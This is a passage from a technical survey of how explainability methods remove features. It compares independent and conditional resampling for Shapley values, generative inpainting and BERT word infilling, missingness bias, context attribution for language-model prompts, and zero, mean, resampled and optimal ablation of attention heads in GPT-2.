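Most of these interpretations assume an optimal model, which Covert and colleagues admit is rare in practice. One interpretation, the information that features carry about the model's own output, doesn't need this assumption. Covert and colleagues also accept that conditional resampling can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and suggest that other rules may suit people who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

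### Impossible combinations

Independent resampling can produce impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would make the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a more routine case, in which a developer adds the product of two features as a third feature, x3 = x1·x2. If a researcher keeps x1 and x2 but resamples x3, almost every resulting input breaks the equation.

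Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences for permutation importance, which independently resamples a single feature by shuffling its column and records how much the model's error rises. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, so they knew the right ranking. Features x1 to x5 all had a weight of 1, and only x1 and x2 were correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, random forests and neural networks ranked the features correctly. Linear models did so in both cases.

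The problem therefore arises only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. Hooker and Mentch show this in a random forest trained on an outcome that depends only on x1. When x1 and x2 are strongly correlated, the data contain hardly any cases with a high x1 and a low x2. In that region, each tree averages training cases from one neighbouring region or another, so the forest's output varies with x2. Shuffling moves many cases into this nearly empty region, which makes x2 look important.

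The forest does respond to x2 there, so independent resampling describes the forest accurately. It misdescribes only the process that produced the data, which is what Hooker and Mentch judge it against.

That reply works less well when the question is why the model made a particular decision. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In one point in a hundred, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector found all of these outliers, and a correct explanation of each should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Independent resampling failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Mixing values from different points had created new outliers, so the detector was reacting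 to the replacements. Conditional resampling made far fewer mistakes, though it helped that the researchers knew the true distribution.

Independent scores depend on outputs that ordinary testing never checks, so a model's explanation can mislead people about how it treats real cases. Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predict income from census data and agree on 98.5% of people. Independent resampling gave sex no importance in one of them, while conditional resampling produced similar explanations for both. A regulator who saw only the independent explanations could clear one model and fail the other, even though their decisions are almost the same.

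### The cost of conditioning

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent and conditional resampling a "catch-22", because conditional resampling also has faults. It gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and it makes scores depend on which columns the researcher counts as features.

The two-feature model illustrates their argument. Its conditional Shapley values on the input (1,1) are 0.3 and 0.3. If we add a third column, x3, that always equals x2 and that the model ignores, x1 still adds 0.4 when it comes first in the order and 0.2 when it comes after x2, x3 or both. But x1 now comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half, so its score falls to ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.27, and x2 and x3 get 0.17 each. Together, the two copies have gained credit at the expense of x1, although no prediction has changed. Under independent resampling, x3 would get 0 and adding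 it would leave the other scores unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 is a copy made from x1, x1 always comes first, so the conditional scores in the copied-feature example become 1 and 0. This matches independent resampling only because the model happens to use the original. If x1 were the copy and x2 the original, x2 would get all the credit even though the model never uses it. The method also requires knowing which feature was copied from the other. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a causal-discovery algorithm to infer such relations from the data, but no algorithm could distinguish an original from an exact copy using their values alone.

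### "True to the model or true to the data"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional resampling should depend on its purpose. In their view, independent resampling is true to the model and suits people who want to understand a particular model, while conditional resampling is true to the data and suits people who use a model to learn about the world.

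For the first purpose they used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the mean. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent resampling than with the one from conditional resampling. As in the test by Janzing and colleagues, the scoring method favours one side. The model was linear on the scale they measured, so independent scores identify exactly the features whose replacement by the mean changes the output most. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, which is often false of their actual finances even though the numbers on a form can be changed separately.

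For the second purpose, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional resampling spread credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But independent resampling did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. The choice of model can therefore provide some of the benefit that people expect from the removal rule.

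This settlement rejects the idea that one rule is right for every purpose, and it explains why both answers to the copied-feature example seem reasonable. But it gives little help in judging whether a particular score is trustworthy, because it mostly restates the dispute in new terms. "The model" could mean the program's response to every possible input or only to the inputs it will receive. If x2 is always a copy of x1 in the inputs received, the formulas x1 and 11·x1 − 10·x2 are different models in the first sense but the same model in the second. Independent resampling is true to the model only in the first sense.

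The phrase "the data" is just as ambiguous. Conditional scores describe associations, so a gene that is only correlated with a causal gene also gets credit. The scores also describe the outcome only as accurately as the model predicts it.

An auditor checking for discrimination would need both independent and conditional resampling. Independent resampling is suited to testing whether changing an applicant's recorded sex would change the decision, if the altered records are plausible. The auditor also needs to know whether decisions vary with sex through other features, such as occupation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that conditional resampling can detect this even when the sensitive feature is not an input. In their health example, it gave body mass index a share of the credit in a mortality model that did not include it. A conditional score alone can't establish whether a model uses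 sex directly or through other features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two rules would then agree, but the scores would apply to the new factors, and someone would have to work out what those are.

### Removal rules as decompositions

A removal rule also determines how a function splits into parts. Given v for every subset of two features, the output is the sum of four terms:

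- a constant, v(∅)
- an effect of x1 alone, v({1}) − v(∅)
- an effect of x2 alone, v({2}) − v(∅)
- an interaction, v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

With more features, the term for a group S is the sum of v(T) over every subset T of S, with a plus sign if S∖T has an even number of members and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that a rule for removing any group of features determines one such decomposition, and that every valid additive decomposition comes from some removal rule. An attribution method is then a choice of decomposition, model behaviour and weights for combining the terms. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features in it.

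The four rules from the first section split the same output of the same two-feature model as follows.

| Removal rule | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Independent resampling | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Conditional resampling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

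In each row, the entries before the last column add up to 1. The zero rule treats the whole output as interaction. The mean rule assigns the whole output to each feature, so a negative interaction cancels the double counting. Adding half the interaction to a feature's separate effect gives its Shapley value.

In the copied-feature example, independent resampling gives an effect of 1 for x1 and no other effects. Conditional resampling gives an effect of 1 for each feature and an interaction of −1, although the formula contains only one variable. This interaction comes from the overlap between the features in the data. Whether two features interact, and whether they help or duplicate each other, therefore depends on more than the function. Gevaert and Saeys use the decomposition to determine which methods are guaranteed to have a given property, so researchers don't need to check each method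 separately.

### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Conditional resampling requires estimating the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, for up to 2^d subsets. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the rows of the dataset that match the kept features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when features are continuous. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset, keeping any one feature leaves only that patient's row. Then v(S) equals f(x) for every non-empty S, and all features get the same score regardless of the model. Accepting rows that are close helps, but in their diabetes data the scores changed with the definition of "close", and they found no clear way to choose it.

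Other estimators assume a shape for the distribution or learn it with a second model, often a generative one. Errors in the second model then affect the explanation. Well-known software can also differ from its description. Kumar and colleagues class TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, as a conditional method. But Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed those of independent resampling, and Covert and colleagues conclude that its removal rule is not consistent with any distribution of the features.

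*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates these values with models pretrained on many tables, and describes the conditional definition as standard. In practice, many users get independent Shapley values instead. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), the popular shap package mainly estimates independent values, while shapr estimates conditional ones.

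*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator using copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution. The theory assumes continuous features with a joint density. A feature and its exact copy have no joint density, so the theory doesn't cover the example at the centre of the dispute.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, correct permutation importance with a Gaussian copula, which extends ordinary correlation to features with any distribution. They convert each feature to a bell-curve scale according to its rank, predict one feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors between cases, add them back to the predictions and return the results to the original scale. They prove that the new points follow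 the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the data. The score measures only what a feature adds to all the others, so two identical features would both score zero.

Two other methods fall between independent and conditional resampling. *RelShap* (2026) resamples removed features independently, except that features determined exactly by the kept ones keep their actual values. In its example, the model is a weighted sum of x1 and x2, and x1 determines x2 but not the reverse. Half of the credit that independent resampling gives to x2 moves to x1. This method avoids some impossible inputs but does not address features that are strongly correlated without being exact functions of each other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits interventions to the region where data occur. In its tests, changing a model outside that region no longer altered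 the scores much, but the scores described less accurately how the model's inputs cause its output.

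## Generated replacements and models trained with gaps

Conditional resampling is hardest with images and text, because a dataset almost never contains a second photograph or sentence that matches everything the researcher has kept. One solution is to use a generative model to produce a realistic replacement. Another is to use a model that accepts inputs with parts missing, so the gap doesn't have to be filled.

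### Inpainting images

An inpainting model fills a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used such models to estimate what a classifier would output if it had not seen a region of an image. The probability of class c without the region is

p(c | rest of image) = average of p(c | rest of image, filling), over fillings that the generator produces from the rest of the image.

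This is conditional resampling, with the generator in place of the true distribution of images.

The FIDO method gives each pixel a probability of removal. It draws many masks from these probabilities, fills the masked pixels with the generator, runs the classifier on the results and adjusts the probabilities. It can search for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score (deletion), or the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generator replaces everything else (preservation). The final probabilities form the attribution map. One of the generators worked better when it returned its average prediction than when it returned random samples. Filling pixels with the average prediction is closer to using a mean that adapts to the surroundings than to resampling.

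Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used an inpainter called DeepFill to replace the masked regions in three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME, with one filling for each mask. One of their photographs shows why they wanted realistic fillings. Covering part of a freight car with a grey patch reduced the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391, but greying out the background, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003.

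They also ran LIME on 200 images with 500 masked versions of each. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of the grey versions as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). It spread the inpainted versions almost evenly across its classes. In another test, they slid a square over 1,000 images and looked only at positions outside the main object. A grey square still changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04.

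The final attribution maps improved less. The error in locating the object fell from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.03% for a method that normally blurs the image.

### Dependence on the generator

A generated filling also depends on the generator's abilities. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in an image and used DeepFill to generate the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. It did much better at replacing the bird with background, which is closer to the task it was trained on. A generated beak is evidence for a bird, so it can keep the classifier's score high and make the kept region look more sufficient than it is.

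This affects the choice between deletion and preservation. Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because deletion produced more stray marks in their maps. They suspected deletion was too easy, since a small change almost anywhere can raise the score of one of the 999 wrong classes. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred deletion because the generator could do it well. Their best method located objects with an error of 24.03%, against 27.9% for FIDO with preservation, although the two methods also differ in how they search for a region.

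Measuring how well a filling removes an object is also hard. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still identified the species correctly. It was right for 26.4% of the images when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was greyed out and 8.9% when it was replaced with an inpainted background. They took this as evidence that inpainting removes more of the bird's features. But random noise scored 4.4%, even though it looks nothing like a natural background, so the test can't distinguish removing evidence from confusing the classifier. Some of the correct answers after inpainting may also be legitimate, because the background can help identify the species, as a lake does for a duck.

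### Replacing words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, apply the same idea to text with BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. They hide one word and use BERT to assign a likelihood to every candidate for its position. They then run the classifier on the sentence with each candidate in turn and average the outputs, weighted by likelihood. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they skip candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average, both expressed as log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)).

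One example is the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token reduced this to 0.890, so the comma appeared to matter. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so that replacement hardly affects the weighted average. Over 500 reviews, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

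To remove several words, the method replaces them one at a time, so that each new word fits the ones already chosen. For two words, the likelihood of a pair of replacements is the likelihood of the first multiplied by the likelihood of the second given the first.

The scores compare a word with the words that usually appear in its place. In one review, "bit" counted as evidence against a negative rating because it softened "disappointing", whereas a word such as "very" would have strengthened it. Replacing the word with padding did not reveal this effect.

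### When the generator restores the evidence

A good generator often puts back what the researcher removed. Let q be the likelihood that it gives to the original word, and let m be the classifier's average output over the other candidates. The drop in the output is then

f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m] = (1 − q) × (f(x) − m).

As q approaches 1, the drop approaches 0 for any classifier. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that BERT's first guess was the original word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time in three datasets. When the guess was correct, BERT gave it an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. When q is 0.81, the classifier's probability can drop by at most 0.19. Kim and colleagues' log-odds scores can be larger when the classifier's original probability is very close to 1, but they also approach 0 as q approaches 1.

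Pham and colleagues give an example that pairs a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff with one about people preparing cars for racing. The classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction. BERT predicts "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628, so all three words score near zero, although the contradiction is between the balloons and the cars. They then replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times. The three scores stayed near zero each time, so they contained almost no information about the classifier.

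*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) defends such scores, arguing that the aim is to remove the information a word provides, and that a word already predictable from its context provides almost none. As with tables, these scores help show what a word adds to the rest of the text, but not which words the classifier relies on.

Removing the whole phrase "hot air balloons" would serve both purposes better, because BERT would have to guess what the people were preparing. Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may be more useful for phrases than for single words. Banning "hot" from the candidates would produce the kind of implausible text that infilling is supposed to avoid, because all the alternatives together have a likelihood of only 0.0003.

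The benefit also depends on how much text is missing. Deleting a single word reduced the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so there was little damage for BERT to prevent. Deletion also agreed better with people's judgments about which words mattered. On passages of about 300 tokens, it found 29% of the words that people had marked as important, while infilling found 6%. LIME deletes about half of the words at once, which reduced accuracy by 16 to 26 points. In that case, BERT's replacements improved the scores in tests that retrained the classifier, but not the agreement with people.

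### Leaving patches out of an image

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for changes in a model's output caused by the replacement itself rather than by the loss of information. They measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and removed them in random order, from most to least prominent, or from least to most prominent. They blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50 and omitted them entirely for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

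A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token that includes its position. A researcher can then delete some tokens, and the rest keep their original positions.

ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each image was blacked out. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction much longer, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Its predictions also stayed spread over many classes.

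The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours in place of the missing patches. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked patches for one colour agreed with those for another hardly more than randomly chosen patches did. ViT-S needed no replacement colour, so its explanations did not have this source of disagreement.

Some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. When the researchers blacked out patches for both models, ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the patches. Filling the missing patches with other colours did not solve the problem for ResNet-50. Blurring them reduced the bias but leaked information, since the researchers could still roughly tell what was in a completely blurred photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, their classifier still gave the right class an average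 probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess on ImageNet.

### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without missing parts:

bias = sum over classes of p(masked) × log[p(masked) / p(complete)],

where p(masked) and p(complete) are the shares of masked and complete inputs that get the class. If a classifier labels half of all complete brain scans "healthy" but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

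A bias of 0 is weak evidence that masking works well, because a classifier that ignored the scan and guessed each class at its usual rate would also score 0. A sensible classifier can score badly, too. If 60% of scans are healthy and the mask hides all the evidence, the best single guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of log(1/0.6) = 0.51.

A model that accepts missing values does not necessarily handle them well. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, has a built-in way to process them, but using it on one set of medical records raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213.

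### Training with gaps

Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S on images with half of the patches missing, so that the networks could learn what a gap means. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed, and LIME's explanations of it now did better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S.

If a model learns to predict the true outcome y from inputs with random gaps, its best possible output is p(y | kept features). For an optimal model, conditional resampling gives the same forecast, so masked training can replace the generator. A researcher can also train a separate model for each set of kept features, as Frye and colleagues did for the 1,024 subsets in their drug survey. This is only practical with few features or when removing just one at a time.

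A surrogate is a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's outputs from partial inputs. The original stays unchanged. Take the two-feature model, which outputs 1 only when both features are 1, and suppose the surrogate sees that x1 is 1 while x2 is missing. In the data, the original model outputs 1 in 80% of such cases and 0 in the other 20%. If the surrogate answers g, its average squared error is

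0.8 × (1 − g)² + 0.2 × g²,

which is lowest at g = 0.8. This is exactly v({1}) under conditional resampling. A surrogate therefore avoids the need to generate realistic fillings, but not the other consequences of conditioning.

### Is the retrained model still the model to explain?

Conclusions about a retrained model might not hold for the original, because the two were trained differently. Jain and colleagues relay this serious objection, and their own results support it for ResNet-50, where the original and retrained networks behaved very differently when patches were missing. The original and retrained ViT-S matched closely, which is more reassuring, but two networks can change their predictions equally often and still rely on different features.

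How much the objection matters depends on what the new model learns to predict. In the copied-feature example, a separate model trained without x1 would use x2 and lose no accuracy, so x1, the only feature the original uses, would look unimportant. Retraining on the true outcome can also give credit to a feature the original never learned to use. If a third feature, x3, helps to predict the outcome and is independent of x1 and x2, a model retrained with gaps would use it, so x3 would get credit.

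A surrogate would give x3 no credit, because x3 carries no information about the original's output. But a surrogate learns only from the original's outputs on real data, so the formulas x1 and 11·x1 − 10·x2 would have the same surrogate. Surrogates are suited to showing what information an output reflects, and separate models to showing what information the data contain, but neither is suited to tracing how the original program calculates its output.

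The objection no longer applies if developers train a model on inputs with gaps from the start and then use that model. Explaining how it behaves when parts of the input are missing then explains the model in use. The drawback is that developers must plan for explanations before training.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less compute, MCal, which adjusts only the original network's outputs. It replaces the list of class scores, z, with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. For two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total. The researchers fit these numbers on pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected output on the masked input matches the class that the network predicted for the complete one. MCal is in effect a very small surrogate whose only input is the network's output on the masked input.

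On the medical records where XGBoost's built-in method raised the bias, MCal reduced it to about 0.00002, compared with about 0.006 for retraining. This measure compares only class frequencies, so the result does not prove that MCal recovers the right answers for individual patients. The correction also made classifiers somewhat more accurate on masked inputs and improved LIME and SHAP rankings for brain scans, which is more direct evidence. But MCal only applies six numbers to a network's final scores, so it can't restore information about a tumour that the network has lost through masking.

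### Removing passages from a prompt

Language models accept text of any length, so deleting a sentence or document from a prompt leaves another valid prompt, with no gap to fill. Researchers use this in context attribution to find which parts of a prompt led to a response. They keep the original response fixed and let v(S) be the probability that the model would produce it from a subset S of the passages. To calculate v(S), they multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the response tokens before it.

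Several methods build on this:

- *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) deletes one sentence at a time. It measures how far the model's probabilities for each token of the response shift, and adds up the shifts.
- ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model that predicts the probability of the response from which sentences remain. As *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the weights of the linear model are the scores.
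- *TokenShapley* (2025) defines Shapley values for single tokens of the context, separately for each token of the response.

Measuring the effect of each deletion normally requires running the model again. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid these extra runs by learning to predict the effect from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

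Deleting text can leave a prompt that is valid but odd. If the deleted sentence introduced a person, the next sentence may begin with a "she" that refers to nobody. Whole documents can usually be removed without this problem, but deleting single tokens often leaves broken sentences.

A larger problem is that the model may get the missing information elsewhere. Suppose two passages each state the answer to a question. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for a model that can get it only from the passages and for one that learned it in training.

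| Passages kept | Model that needs the passages | Model that knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Deleting one passage at a time gives both passages a score of 0 in either model. The Shapley value corrects this for the model that needs the passages, giving each ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. For the model that can answer without the passages, any method that compares these probabilities gives both passages 0, because the model fills the gap from memory, much as BERT restores "hot" before "air balloons".

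Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each accompanied by six passages. They trained three language models further on the collection that supplied three of the passages, but not on the one that supplied the other three. They compared the rankings from four attribution methods before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. They also used the scores to predict which passages came from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

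They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports an answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. But a model that knows the answer depends less on the passage, and a lower score correctly reflects this. The mistake is to read a low score as evidence that the passage doesn't support the answer. Deleting the passage can't show whether it supports the answer, so a user who wants to check the answer needs to compare the two.

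The failure to identify the source of the knowledge is a clearer limitation, since no score cut-off did much better than chance. However, the labels record only the extra training, and the models may have read some of the other passages during their original training, whose contents are not public.

The results also show that passages often overlap. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the three passages that one method ranked highest were enough to recover the whole gain in accuracy from the full context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the model could get much of what it needed from the other three.

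## Zero, mean, resampled and optimised values for internal components

At every token position, an attention head adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the residual stream, and later layers calculate with the total. A passage can be deleted from a prompt, but ablating a head means choosing another vector to add in place of the original.

Much of the evidence about this choice comes from one task, indirect-object identification. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John". The usual model is GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks.

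| Ablation | Replacement for the head's vector at each position | Depends on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | No |
| Mean | The head's average vector over a dataset of prompts | No |
| Resample | The head's vector on a randomly drawn other prompt | No |
| Counterfactual | The head's vector on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | The original vector plus random noise | Yes |
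| Optimal | A constant vector, tuned to change the model's outputs as little as possible on average | No |

The first three are the zero, mean and independent resampling rules for input features, applied to activations. A mean over a single prompt is that prompt's own activation, which reveals the prompt. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts separately for each position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so they pooled the later ones.

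Counterfactual ablation needs a matched counterpart for every prompt. In another common task, GPT-2 has to complete "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. The matched prompt changes 1889 to 1801, so that nearly any ending is valid. The choice of matched prompt also affects what is being tested. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to the random one, not whether it produces the right name.

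For some behaviours, no other prompt is a good match for the original. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word along one position, so the activation at "city" would be replaced by the one at "a". Li and Janson give similar examples with misspelled words and with directions in a different order.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, and adding Gaussian noise is partial because the noisy vector still contains the original vector.

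Replacing a component's activation can damage the output in two ways. Deletion removes true information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations and create a combination that did not occur in training.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs. It gives class 1 a probability of 1 on one input and class 2 a probability of 1 on the other, and a single component carries the information about which input it received. Without that information, a sensible classifier would give each class a probability of 0.5. Li and Janson measure damage by KL divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible outputs, where p is the original model's probability and q is the ablated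 model's. The damage from deletion is log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1, and the damage is infinite.

Only the 0.69 reflects the value of the component's information. But a real component may have no setting that leaves the model undecided. If a component always carries strong information about the input, every possible replacement may point to some wrong input.

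### The best constant

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by searching for the least harmful constant. Let f_A(x, a) be the model's output on input x when component A has the value a instead of its own. The average damage from the constant a is

g(a) = average over x of L(f_A(x, a), f(x)),

where L measures how far the ablated output is from the original one. Optimal ablation uses a*, the constant with the lowest g. No formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

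They prove that no total ablation does less average damage than replacing the component with a*. Any total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution, which may have only one value. Because the draw is independent of x, the average damage when the draw is a is g(a). The overall damage is therefore an average of g over the possible draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). The argument doesn't cover partial ablations, whose replacements can be chosen to suit each input.

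The two-feature model from the first section is a numerical example of this. It outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. We can treat x2 as the component and let L be the squared difference between the outputs.

| Replacement for x2 | Ablated output | Where it is wrong | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always 0 | (1,1), 40% of cases | 0.4 |
| Independent resampling | x1 for half of the draws, 0 for the rest | Half of the draws for (1,1) and (1,0) | 0.25 |
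| Mean (0.5) | x1 | (1,0), 10% of cases | 0.1 |
| Optimal | x1 | (1,0), 10% of cases | 0.1 |

Resampling uses 0 for half of the draws and 1 for the other half. These constants have gaps of 0.4 and 0.1, so resampling has their average, 0.25. Any constant above 0.2 and up to 1.2 gives the minimum gap of 0.1, and the mean falls in this range by luck. If the threshold were 1.6 instead of 1.2, the model's output would be the same on every real input, but the mean would have a gap of 0.4, the same as zero, while the optimal gap would still be 0.1. Li and Janson show that the mean is guaranteed to be the best constant if L is the squared difference and the rest of the model is linear in the component's activation, with coefficients unrelated to that activation.

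Plausible values can also spoof the model. If we draw x2 only from cases with the same x1, every combination is real, but the gap is 0.16 because the drawn x2 is often 0 when the actual x2 is 1, or the reverse.

The proof also assumes that we measure the damage separately for each draw. Calculations of Shapley values usually average the outputs first, which can give less damage than any constant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if its only component is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the component is 0 or 1 equally often. Any constant makes the output wrong half of the time, so the average squared gap is 0.5. The average output over resampled values is 0.5, which has a squared gap of 0.25 from either answer. So optimal ablation gives the least damage for a single run of the network, but the output of that run isn't always the best guess that someone could make without the component.

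### How much of the damage is spoofing?

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the indirect-object task and used KL divergence to measure the damage.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
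| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant does only a ninth as much damage as zero. Neither replacement contains information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage from zero to spoofing. On this reading, spoofing causes at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resampling and 67% from the mean. The shares could be higher, because the optimal constant may also spoof the model.

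The last column suggests that spoofing inflates components' gaps by different factors, which is a problem because researchers mostly want to compare the components' importance. The column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, and the two rankings differ considerably for zero ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because its replacements fit the rest of the prompt. But its ranking isn't necessarily correct. They note that it removes less information than optimal ablation and still does more damage, which they take as evidence that it spoofs the model too. The correlation of 0.907 therefore shows only that two reasonable methods mostly agree.

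They also compared an optimised constant with Gaussian noise in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. The researcher corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores some of the original activations and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. In GPT-2-XL, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered up to 20.2% with noise and up to 42.6% with the constant. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

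The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to maximise recovery. The low values in the middle layers are better evidence that the constant helps to locate recall, because the same training would have raised those values too if that were possible.

### Self-repair

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component if nothing else about the model changed. Importance can also mean how much the component does when the model runs normally. These two measures differ if another component can take over when this one is removed.

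Suppose the right answer is the first name in half of the prompts and the second name in the other half. A main head writes +1 for the first name and −1 for the second, and the output is the sum of what the heads write. A backup head can compute the same value but writes it only when the main head's output is 0. Replacing the main head's output with 0 therefore makes the backup write the right value, so the output doesn't change and the optimal gap is 0. Resampling gives the main head the wrong sign in half of the draws, and the backup writes nothing because the main head's output is never 0. The output is off by 2 in those draws, so the average squared gap is ½ × 4 = 2. Optimal ablation correctly shows that the model could manage without the main head, while resampling correctly shows that the model's answers normally depend on it.

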